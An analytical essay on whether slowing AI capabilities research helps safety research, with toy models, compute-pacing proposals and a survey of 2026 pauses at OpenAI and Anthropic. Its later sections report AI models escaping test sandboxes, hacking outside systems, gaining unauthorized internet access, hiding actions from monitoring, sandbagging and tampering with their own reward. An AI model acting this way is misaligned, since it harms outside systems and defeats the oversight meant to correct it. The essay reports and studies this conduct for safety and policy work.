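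One commenter replied that independence matters more, because people whose salaries depend on building AGI are less trustworthy on the subject, and that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio gain credibility from not working at leading companies. The post's author answered that Russell and Bengio had earned their reputations by publishing capabilities research, which withdrawal discourages. They turned out to disagree mostly about timing. The commenter thought this effect would take decades, while the author thought it could take less than ten years, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and had raised the profile of AI risk by 2022.

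Both are partly right, because reputation depends on past work and independence depends on a person's current employer. A well-known researcher who resigns keeps their reputation and gains independence, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google in 2023. A student who never enters the field gains neither. Staying can also damage credibility, since Byrnes observed that people can look hypocritical if they campaign against AGI while working to build it.

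In the example, the 1,000 people who leave are already capabilities researchers and the new capability is only two years away, so their departure should do little harm to the public case for caution. It might help if they explain why they left. They would lose influence inside their companies, though, and a letter from current employees may attract more attention than one from former employees. Discouraging students from entering the field would matter more if powerful AI were 15 years away. Even then, as another commenter noted, if many talented people refused to work on capabilities, their refusal would itself change expert opinion.

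### How many of the 300 jobs would go

The example's loss of 300 jobs looks too high under most measures of where safety research happens. The table compares four of these measures. The last row uses the paper counts in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* for five leading companies and several leading universities. The third column assumes that half of the companies' safety jobs disappear and that nobody who loses one continues elsewhere. The fourth column shows the safety work done by the time the capability arrives, as a percentage of what would have been done without the withdrawal. It uses the usual exponents and weights everyone equally.

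| Measure | Companies' share | Jobs lost out of 1,000 | Safety work done by arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers with an author at one of three companies | 10 percent | 50 | 101 percent |
| Staff in the field survey | 15 percent | 73 | 99 percent |
| The same, with Glass.ai's count for companies | 41 percent | 205 | 89 percent |
| Papers from leading companies and universities | 37 percent | 184 | 90 percent |

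Companies would have to cut 73 percent of their safety staff to lose 300 jobs, even on the measure most favourable to that figure. By the field survey's count, they employ fewer than 300 safety staff. An estimate of 50 to 200 lost jobs seems easier to defend, and some of the people who lost them would find other work in safety. If the loss is near 50, safety research roughly breaks even.

But the table leaves out the harm to researchers who keep their jobs. If worse access to models and less exchange of ideas made each of them 10 percent less productive, the effect on safety research would be about the same as losing another 140 of its 1,000 jobs. The total would then fall to 91 percent of the original in the top row and 80 percent in the row that uses Glass.ai's count. The 10 percent is a guess, probably too high for people who already work at universities with open models and possibly too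 low for those who test unreleased ones.

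## What safety research gains from extra time and compute

A slowdown can give safety research more time before each new level of capability, and it may free up chips and staff from capabilities research. Those resources won't necessarily go to safety research, though. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, describes pacing as moving resources out of dangerous kinds of automated AI research once that research passes a set threshold. The resources would go either to making further automation safer or to spreading existing AI more widely, and chips used to serve more customers do little for safety research.

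In the example, if company A's 12-month pause delays the new capability by six months, the 1,000 safety researchers can do 25 percent more work. If A also moves 1,000 of its capabilities researchers into safety research for that year, the number of safety researchers doubles. With the safety exponent of 0.7, safety research then goes 62 percent faster during the year, and the total gain rises from 25 to 56 percent. This assumes that the newcomers are as good as the existing researchers. It also assumes that extra people can speed up the work that matters most, which Soares denies.

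### Serial and parallel research

Soares divides alignment research into parallel work, which many people can do at once, and serial work, which takes a certain number of calendar years however many people work on it. In his toy model, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and nobody can shorten them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but anything that brings AGI forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

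He uses this against people who say their research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks they usually give up scarce serial time to get parallel work done sooner.

He thinks work that stays close to the behavior of existing models is mostly parallel, because many people can observe models at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly serial. In his view, mathematics and physics often advanced by building on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old ideas but young enough to look elsewhere, found better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a field of any size will struggle to complete them in five years.

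Soares has also noticed that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes don't speed each other up, and most new people with a promising idea set off in a new direction. Good colleagues and support staff might make one such person twice as fast, but Soares tried several ways of getting more than one leading researcher to work in the same direction, and failed. If every programme needed 30 years, starting ten more today wouldn't produce a solution any sooner.

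In the example of individual withdrawal, the resignations delay the capability by a month and reduce the safety work done by 19 percent. If serial work limits progress on alignment, and the people doing it keep their jobs, the 19 percent loss hardly matters and the extra month helps a little.

But in the toy model, a short delay may achieve little. If 25 years of serial work remain and AGI is ten years away, the work will still be unfinished after an extra year. A delay helps only if it moves the arrival of AGI past the date when the serial work is complete. Nobody knows that date, so it is better to think of a delay as raising the chance that the work finishes in time. If the remaining serial work is equally likely to take any time from zero to 25 years, and AGI arrives within that period, each year of delay adds four percentage points to that chance, and one month adds a third of a point.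 Soares's argument therefore supports long delays much more than short ones.

### Would better models help more?

Many alignment researchers think they lack good evidence more than they lack time. One wrote in reply to Soares that little current alignment work seems serial, meaning that each step must wait for the one before it. Much of the conceptual work seemed confused to this researcher because nobody had real systems that clearly showed planning or agency. Without such systems, the researcher argued, it is very hard to tell progress from ideas that merely sound right. Someone else answered that this criticizes existing work but doesn't show what alignment will require. Researchers can test some concepts on networks small enough to understand fully.

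In interpretability, for example, a commenter pointed out that people can't make sense of the features inside a small network trained on handwritten digits, but can mostly understand those inside a large network trained on photographs. Researchers might have learned less from years of studying the small network than from a few months with the large one. Soares accepts that some experiments need better models, but he thinks researchers understand far less than they could learn from today's models, and that once a truly dangerous model exists, there will be too little time to study it.

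Another commenter questioned whether alignment needs a complete theory, suggesting that researchers might develop practical methods good enough to align AI at about human level, then use those systems to help align more capable ones. This works only if the methods stay ahead of capabilities, which the commenter expected would require an agreement not to build systems more powerful than anyone can align. So even if alignment research can succeed alongside capabilities research, it may need a slowdown at some point.

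If Belrose is right that alignment research needs better models to learn from, slowing capabilities also slows alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that capable models can do alignment research themselves, though they present this as part of a case for racing that they reject overall.

Suppose a fraction q of safety progress comes from time spent at a given level of capability, and the rest comes from the arrival of better models. A slowdown that makes the path 25 percent longer then adds 25 × q percent to the safety research done by the end of the path. The gain is 25 percent if all the progress comes from time, 12.5 percent if half does, and zero if none does.

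Nobody seems to have estimated q, or the share of alignment research that is serial. A first step would be to list the open problems of ten years ago and check which were solved with better models, which with larger teams, and which only through years of thought. Problems on which neither models nor staff made any difference would support Soares. The first months of a pause would also provide evidence. If safety researchers kept getting good results from the existing models, that would show they had not yet learned all they could from them. If the good results stopped, that would support the critics.

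### Pacing by compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week in response to the employees' letter, proposes four ways to slow the leading companies.

- In a temporary pause, companies stop improving their best models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers.
- Under compute floors, at least 70 percent of compute serves customers and at least 25 percent goes to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities.
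- Under a lag, companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- Under a risk cap, outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and it has to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

The proposal assumes that the US government enforces these rules, but adds that an agreement between companies might be enough for some of them.

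Safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, which complicates requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the code and results of research done with the reserved compute. A company that used it for capabilities would then be spending its own compute on work that also benefits its competitors. However, a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The group suggests starting with a minimum of 5 percent and raising it once the arrangement works. In its modelling, the group assumes that the 25 percent for safety helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly, which doubles the effective effort on capabilities.

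The proposal gives some numbers "for the sake of example". At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance that AI irreversibly takes over would be 75 percent. A risk cap could reduce that chance to about 40 percent without letting China overtake.

### How compute becomes safety knowledge

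Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model of a single company around these numbers. The company starts with half its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge at the speed

speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05),

where s is safety's share of compute. Half of normal learning needs no reserved compute, since the company learns something just by watching its models in use. The other half grows only with the square root of safety's share.

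| Safety's share of compute | Learning speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 percent | 1.00 |
| 25 percent | 1.62 |
| 55 percent | 2.16 |
| 100 percent | 2.74 |

A pause that moves all capabilities compute into safety research raises safety's share from 5 to 55 percent, but this 11-fold increase makes learning only 2.16 times as fast. The first increases help most, so a company could get a good part of the benefit by giving safety research a quarter of its compute. These results depend on a formula whose shape Gan chose as an illustration. In it, only part of learning depends on reserved compute, and that part grows with the square root of the compute. If all learning depended on reserved compute in this way, the same pause would make learning 3.3 times as fast.

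The next step turns knowledge into protection. A month of learning at normal speed adds 0.0861 to the stock, and a stock of S multiplies the danger of every later model by e^−S. One normal month therefore removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. A 12-month pause with safety at 55 percent adds

0.0861 × 2.16 × 12 = 2.23,

which leaves e^−2.23, or about 11 percent, of the later danger.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−H. The 75 percent risk at full speed corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. After the pause, 11 percent of that remains, about 0.149. Running the existing model for the extra year adds 0.011, bringing the total to 0.16, which is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

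The table compares different uses of the same 12-month pause at the start of the 18 months. In each case, the company then follows its original path exactly a year late. The figure for the pause spent only serving customers comes from applying Gan's equations.

| What the company does | Later danger that remains | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pause | 100 percent | 75 percent |
| Pauses, with all compute serving customers | 60 percent | 57 percent |
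| Pauses, with safety research still at 5 percent | 36 percent | 40 percent |
| Pauses, with safety research at 55 percent | 11 percent | 15 percent |

The 40 percent in the third row is an input, because Gan chose the value 0.0861 to make the model reproduce the AI Futures Project's figure. The other rows depend on that choice. The AI Futures Project was describing a risk cap, however, and Gan assumed that it would work like a one-year pause with no growth in compute. The table therefore shows what follows from one group's judgements, and it isn't evidence that a pause would reduce the risk by 60 points.

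Gan acknowledges this, writing that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard". The 75 percent is also much higher than most estimates. He cites a forecasting group that put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates were 5 to 10 percent.

His results for other levels of productivity are therefore more useful than any single row. The next table shows how much a 12-month pause with safety at 55 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe when research removes less or more danger than the fitted value. In this table, the company returns to full speed with all the chips it has accumulated, so the reduction at the fitted value is 55 points instead of 60.

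| Productivity of safety research | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the fitted value | 21 points |
| Half | 35 points |
| The fitted value | 55 points |
| One and a half times | 66 points |

Gan rescales the danger in each row so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. In this model, the pause is worthwhile even when safety research is quite unproductive, if the company spends the pause on that research.

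### Danger per month and danger per step

Waiting can also add to the danger. Gan distinguishes "state hazard", which builds up each month a model of a given capability runs, from "step hazard", which comes from building a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. Suppose running today's model has a hazard of 0.01 a month and building the next one adds 0.05 once. If a company waits six months before building the next model, it adds 0.06 of state hazard, and the step still adds 0.05 unless the company has learned something in the meantime that makes the step safer.

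If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk. In Gan's scenario, which attributes half the danger to months and half to steps, compute floors that delay the final milestone by a year would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 21-month lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous to run.

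A pause at the start would still reduce the risk by 4.7 points, even if nobody learned anything. The early model is fairly safe to run, and the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster because it has more chips. This result is fragile because it assumes that building models twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month, but rushing might also make each step more dangerous.

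People's views of a pause depend on how much of the danger they think builds up over time and how much they think comes with each advance in capability. A pause without safety research offers little to someone who mostly fears what companies will do with the models they already have. For someone who mostly fears the next training run, a pause delays the danger but lowers the total risk only if it produces knowledge.

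### Learning first

The policy that Gan examines most closely goes further than a normal pause, because the company serves no customers for two and a half years. For the first 12 months, it puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can match the old pace of capabilities research with only 12.5 percent of the total and keep the other 87.5 percent in safety research.

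Gan asks whether such a policy can meet two conditions. The hazard from all companies together must never exceed 0.0492 a month, and no milestone can arrive more than a year late, which is roughly the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model by the end would be about 57 times too dangerous to run under the hazard limit, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, the work takes longer than 30 months and no policy can meet both conditions.

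The learn-first policy needs a research productivity of at least 0.69. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75 percent assumes the higher fitted productivity. With productivity at 0.69 and nothing else changed, Gan's equations give a risk of about 88 percent at full speed. At the fitted productivity, the policy lowers the risk from 75 percent to 2 percent.

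Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it for the first two. A company that adopted the policy alone would struggle to survive. If the productivity of safety research matches the fitted value, companies could keep both promises with a gentler version that includes 7.5 months of learning. Customers would then lose about 4 percent of the five-year value, and the remaining risk would be 8 percent. Better evidence about productivity would therefore greatly reduce the value lost to restraint, because companies wouldn't have to prepare for the worst case.

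These results assume that knowledge from early models still protects people from later ones. If only half of it carries over from the start to the end of the 18 months, a 12-month pause at the start with safety at 55 percent reduces the risk by 44 percentage points instead of 60, leaving 31 percent instead of 15. The learn-first policy then needs a productivity of 1.07 to work as promised, which is more than the fitted value. Even a regulator who took the AI Futures Project's numbers as exact couldn't rely on the policy in that case.

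### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in AI development. It objects to fixed compute shares because most of the time they add comes at fairly low levels of capability. Each extra month is worth more later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting today would clearly help, while others expect it to be neutral or weakly good.

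In Gan's model, an early pause usually does at least as well as a later one. The table shows how long after AI automates coding it is best to start a 12-month pause, with safety at 55 percent. Productivity either stays constant or triples by the end of the 18 months.

| Productivity | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction at the best time |
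|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, while a company that waits has already been exposed to some of it. Waiting is better only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value, and even then the gain is about three points. The start in month 9.2 is also early in terms of capabilities. The company has covered only 18 percent of the distance by then, because capabilities grow much faster towards the end.

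Starting a pause too late is worse than starting it too early. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. With constant productivity and full transfer, a pause that begins after month 16.7 increases the risk, because the company spends the year running a very dangerous model and has little danger left to prevent.

The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore partly about how much better safety research gets. Gan assumes a threefold improvement. If AI systems made safety research 30 times as productive near the end, waiting could be worth much more. Companies would still have to recognise the right moment and stop, within a period of months when they are making their fastest progress.

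### Safety research by AI systems

The best evidence that safety research is becoming more productive comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in a model, such as deception, flattery of users and giving in to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve the model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it much less capable.

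The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. The improvements also held in a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to design a method, but their methods did worse than the agents'. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

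The comparison probably favors the agents. The human researchers had to design their methods in a single attempt, and the study compared these with the best of the agents' methods. Eight hours is also very little time for research. But companies can run many agents at once, so the result matters even if an experienced person with a month would have done better.

The success on larger models is encouraging evidence on Gan's question about how much knowledge carries over. But a 4.7-fold increase is modest, and a method that stops a larger model from flattering users may still fail on one that can detect when people are testing it.

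The study covers failures that people have already described well and can measure. In Soares's terms, this is parallel work, and he could accept every result without changing his mind. To test his view against his critics', researchers could give the agents a problem that has no established metric, such as working out what it would mean for a system much smarter than people to have safe goals, and ask experts whether the agents had made progress.

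*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites an argument that alignment may be harder to automate than capabilities because some alignment tasks are unsafe to verify. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to seize control to see whether it would. The paper also cites a 2025 Anthropic post on how automated researchers can subtly sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A model with bad aims might do this when asked to study its own faults. The AI Futures Project's lag is partly a response to this danger, since it delays the point at which AI systems can sabotage research or give the next model their own goals.

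AI systems might also shorten serial work. Epoch AI points out that automation could speed up research in ways other than adding simulated researchers, because each AI system might develop better research judgement much faster than people can. If so, such systems might do 25 years' worth of human thinking in far less time. This would be a strong reason to save some of the available delay for later, but only if people could trust the results.

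For now, it seems sensible for a company with six months to spare to use some of that time early and some later. Early time is safer to use, and its results can protect every later model. Later time may produce more per month, but it depends on AI helpers that people can't fully check.

### The example with time and compute

Suppose companies A, B and C all pause for 12 months, so the new capability arrives after 36 months instead of 24. They do 40 percent of safety research, which is about their share based on Glass.ai's count of company staff. During the pause, they raise safety's share of their compute from 5 to 55 percent, which makes their safety research 2.16 times as fast under Gan's formula. The table compares this pause with the resignation of the 1,000 concerned researchers, using the usual exponents and equal weights.

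| | Months until the capability arrives | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 24 | 100 percent |
| 1,000 researchers resign and 300 safety jobs disappear | 25 | 81 percent |
| The companies pause, with safety's share unchanged | 36 | 150 percent |
| The companies pause and move compute to safety | 36 | 173 percent |

The first column of numbers is more relevant if alignment mostly needs serial time, and the second is more relevant if it needs more researchers and experiments. The joint pause does better than the resignations in both columns. Moving compute adds no serial time, but it adds 23 points to the safety work, about half as much as the extra year does.

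The estimate for the pause assumes that researchers still have a year's worth of things to learn from existing models. If half of safety progress came from getting better models, the extra year alone would add 25 percent to the safety work instead of 50.

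## Slowdowns that have happened and what they changed

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work several times in 2026, usually for a few weeks. These pauses show which work a company stops when it announces a pause and how it spends the time, though neither company set them up as experiments.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes what the company paused afterwards. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest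 planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on August 28, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, but on September 1 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It had also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a new model that had unusually strong hacking abilities but had played no part in the July attack.

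OpenAI began a second pause around September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause was slightly shorter than the summer one but seems to have covered more, since it also stopped internal use of the models.

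OpenAI spent part of those 11 days having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

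KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 because its researchers had safety concerns. Halting a rollout differs from halting research because the model already exists, and withholding it from customers doesn't by itself stop the company from using it to build the next one. Withholding the model probably reduces revenue and gives rivals less to copy, so it may slow the field a little, but much less than an equally long halt in research would.

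### Anthropic's pauses

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to disclose a pause in training. Its models had also got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of training tasks) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitoring system.

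Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to the same post. This effort was separate from the summer pause. It began in early April, well before the company discovered the incidents. Researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

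In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or ways for a model to cheat. The spring slowdown got less attention than the summer one, but it may have taken more people away from their usual work.

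*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and that no incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security in January.

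Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 others were also moving. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had kept updating its best existing ones.

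| When in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
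| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

Neither company ever stopped all capabilities research. Amodei still considers a full stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and would stop only if he concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

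### Did capabilities research slow down?

OpenAI says its new security requirements caused great cost and delays to frontier research, but it doesn't say how long the delays were. Outsiders can't easily work out the length from release dates. Astra began reaching customers on September 3, but OpenAI hadn't announced an earlier date for comparison. The large run that OpenAI held until August 28 was for later versions of Astra, so holding it couldn't have changed the date of Astra's first release.

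Anthropic's schedule is no easier to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still accepts that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. That seems right about an outright lie, but if the schedule already had six weeks of slack, employees might not think anyone had lied.

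The blog post also lists models that Anthropic released in the meantime: Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. These releases are weak evidence against a slowdown because companies train and test a model for months before releasing it. The effect of a pretraining delay in November should appear in 2027 releases, if at all.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's announcement. The rise may not show that investors expected no serious loss, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to the blog post, and the delay was already in the prospectus.

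Epoch AI's capabilities index doesn't show a slowdown either. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the usual rise since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year. But OpenAI had probably done most of the work on Astra before the summer pause, and a pause of this length would be hard to see in the index anyway. At 15 points a year, a complete two-week halt would reduce the rise by about 0.6 points. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so they would have reduced it by about one point even if all capabilities research had stopped.

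A little statistics shows how hard it is to detect such a small loss. Suppose new models typically land about two points above or below the trend, which is an invented figure. The average of n models then has a standard error of 2/√n, and the difference between the averages for n models before a pause and n after it has a standard error of 2√(2/n). If x is the number of points lost, and we want x to be at least twice that error,

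n ≥ 32/x².

| Complete halt | Points lost | Models needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.6 | About 100 |
| 25 days | 1.0 | About 30 |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | 11 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 3 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 1 |

Frontier companies release perhaps a handful of important models a year, so a pause has to last months to be detectable. The table also makes detection look easier than it is, because it is calculated as if the trend were known and the halt were complete. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining alone would delay progress by two to three days, which would be about a tenth of a point on the index.

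Progress may also speed up for other reasons during a pause. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If that help grew quickly over the year, a company could progress faster after a pause than before it, even though the pause caused a delay.

Some of the new safety measures may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, and this monitoring continues after training resumes. If the monitored inference makes up half of a company's research compute and the company can't buy more chips, monitoring leaves 1/1.1, or 91 percent, of the compute for research. With the earlier exponent of 0.6 on compute, research would slow by 5.6 percent, losing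 20 days of progress over a year, compared with at most 14 days from the two-week pause.

### Safety research or security work?

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. The company's own posts don't give the number of people or chips it moved, and they mostly describe security work. OpenAI isolated its research environments from the internet and from each other, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access. Anthropic similarly blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters. By November, it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

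Security work can prevent serious harm. A model that can't reach the internet can't hack another company, and one that nobody can steal is less likely to end up with a careless developer. But it mostly doesn't teach researchers how to train the next model not to try to exceed its limits. Patching a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) adds to Gan's stock of safety knowledge only if the company learns something it can use on later models, and a more capable model may find a new way out.

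Monitoring falls somewhere between the two. In OpenAI's system, detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Building it probably taught the company something about recognising a misbehaving model. Anthropic also had to solve a research problem before it could use its new classifier in training, because a model punished whenever the classifier caught it might learn to evade the classifier.

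The pauses also interrupted some safety research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first so that it could resume before other work, which suggests that some of it had been paused. The September pause stopped internal use of the frontier models, which safety researchers presumably needed too. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, which are a form of safety testing. When a company halts risky activity, it will often also halt research on risky models.

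There are some signs of new safety results. Along with its August post, Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is useful alignment research because it connects a specific mistake in training to dangerous behavior. But Anthropic had been researching cheating in training long before July, so the pause may have had little to do with this experiment.

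OpenAI reports that in a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, tried to access forbidden systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running lines of alignment work for the improvement, so the two-week pause can't explain much of it. But within a month of Astra's release, another research model had reached the internet, and OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of unauthorized behavior.

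The clearest sign of growth so far is Anthropic's transfer of 100 or more staff in November, though the company hasn't said how many will work on alignment rather than in other areas such as security. If 25 of them worked on alignment, Anthropic's safety staff would grow by about 60 percent by the field survey's count of 40, or about 20 percent by Glass.ai's count of 119. It also isn't clear whether the transferred staff will stay after January. Most of the teams that moved in spring went back within a few months.

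### Three pauses in biology

Biologists have paused research on purpose too, and enough time has passed to see what followed.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about spreading genes from animal viruses. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975 replaced it with containment rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Berg later recalled that everyone had observed the moratorium.

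The evidence on the moratorium's effects consists mainly of histories and participants' memories. There seems to be no study with a comparison group, and the field was too young to have an established trend from which to measure a loss. The moratorium delayed the banned experiments by at most about seven months, while other genetic research continued. In 1978, three years after it ended, US containment rules led Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard to take an insulin experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England.

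Safety work grew in this case. Participants at Asilomar wanted bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama spent about the next year developing a strain that US authorities approved in 1976. The moratorium resembles the AI pauses of 2026 quite closely, since the scientists doing the work stopped particular experiments until they could contain them better. However, biologists could test whether a weakened strain survived, while there is no equally clear test of whether an AI system will stay safe once it is more capable. Berg's colleagues also weren't competing to sell a product, unlike AI companies.

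The second case is a pause on bird flu research that began in January 2012, when 39 flu researchers agreed to stop experiments that might make the H5N1 virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned a 60-day pause but extended it to a year, and US-funded laboratories had to wait a little longer for new rules. The signatories led many of the main groups in the field, so few other laboratories could take up the work.

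So few laboratories did these experiments that statistics on their output would mean little. Publication dates would be misleading, because the two studies that had started the controversy came out during the pause, in May and June 2012, but the experiments were finished before it began. The year gave governments time to write rules for reviewing such work, but nobody seems to have measured whether biosafety research grew. The pause's extension from two months to twelve is its most relevant feature for AI. Anthropic's delay could also run past its planned end if the company isn't satisfied in January, though a company with close rivals will find that harder than flu researchers who had all stopped together.

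The best measurement of a slowdown's effects comes from a restriction that scientists didn't choose. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern counted later papers that cited the field's founding articles. They compared the change in US output after 2001 with the changes elsewhere and in similar research that the policy didn't affect. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed output equally in all the groups, such as a general rise in publishing.

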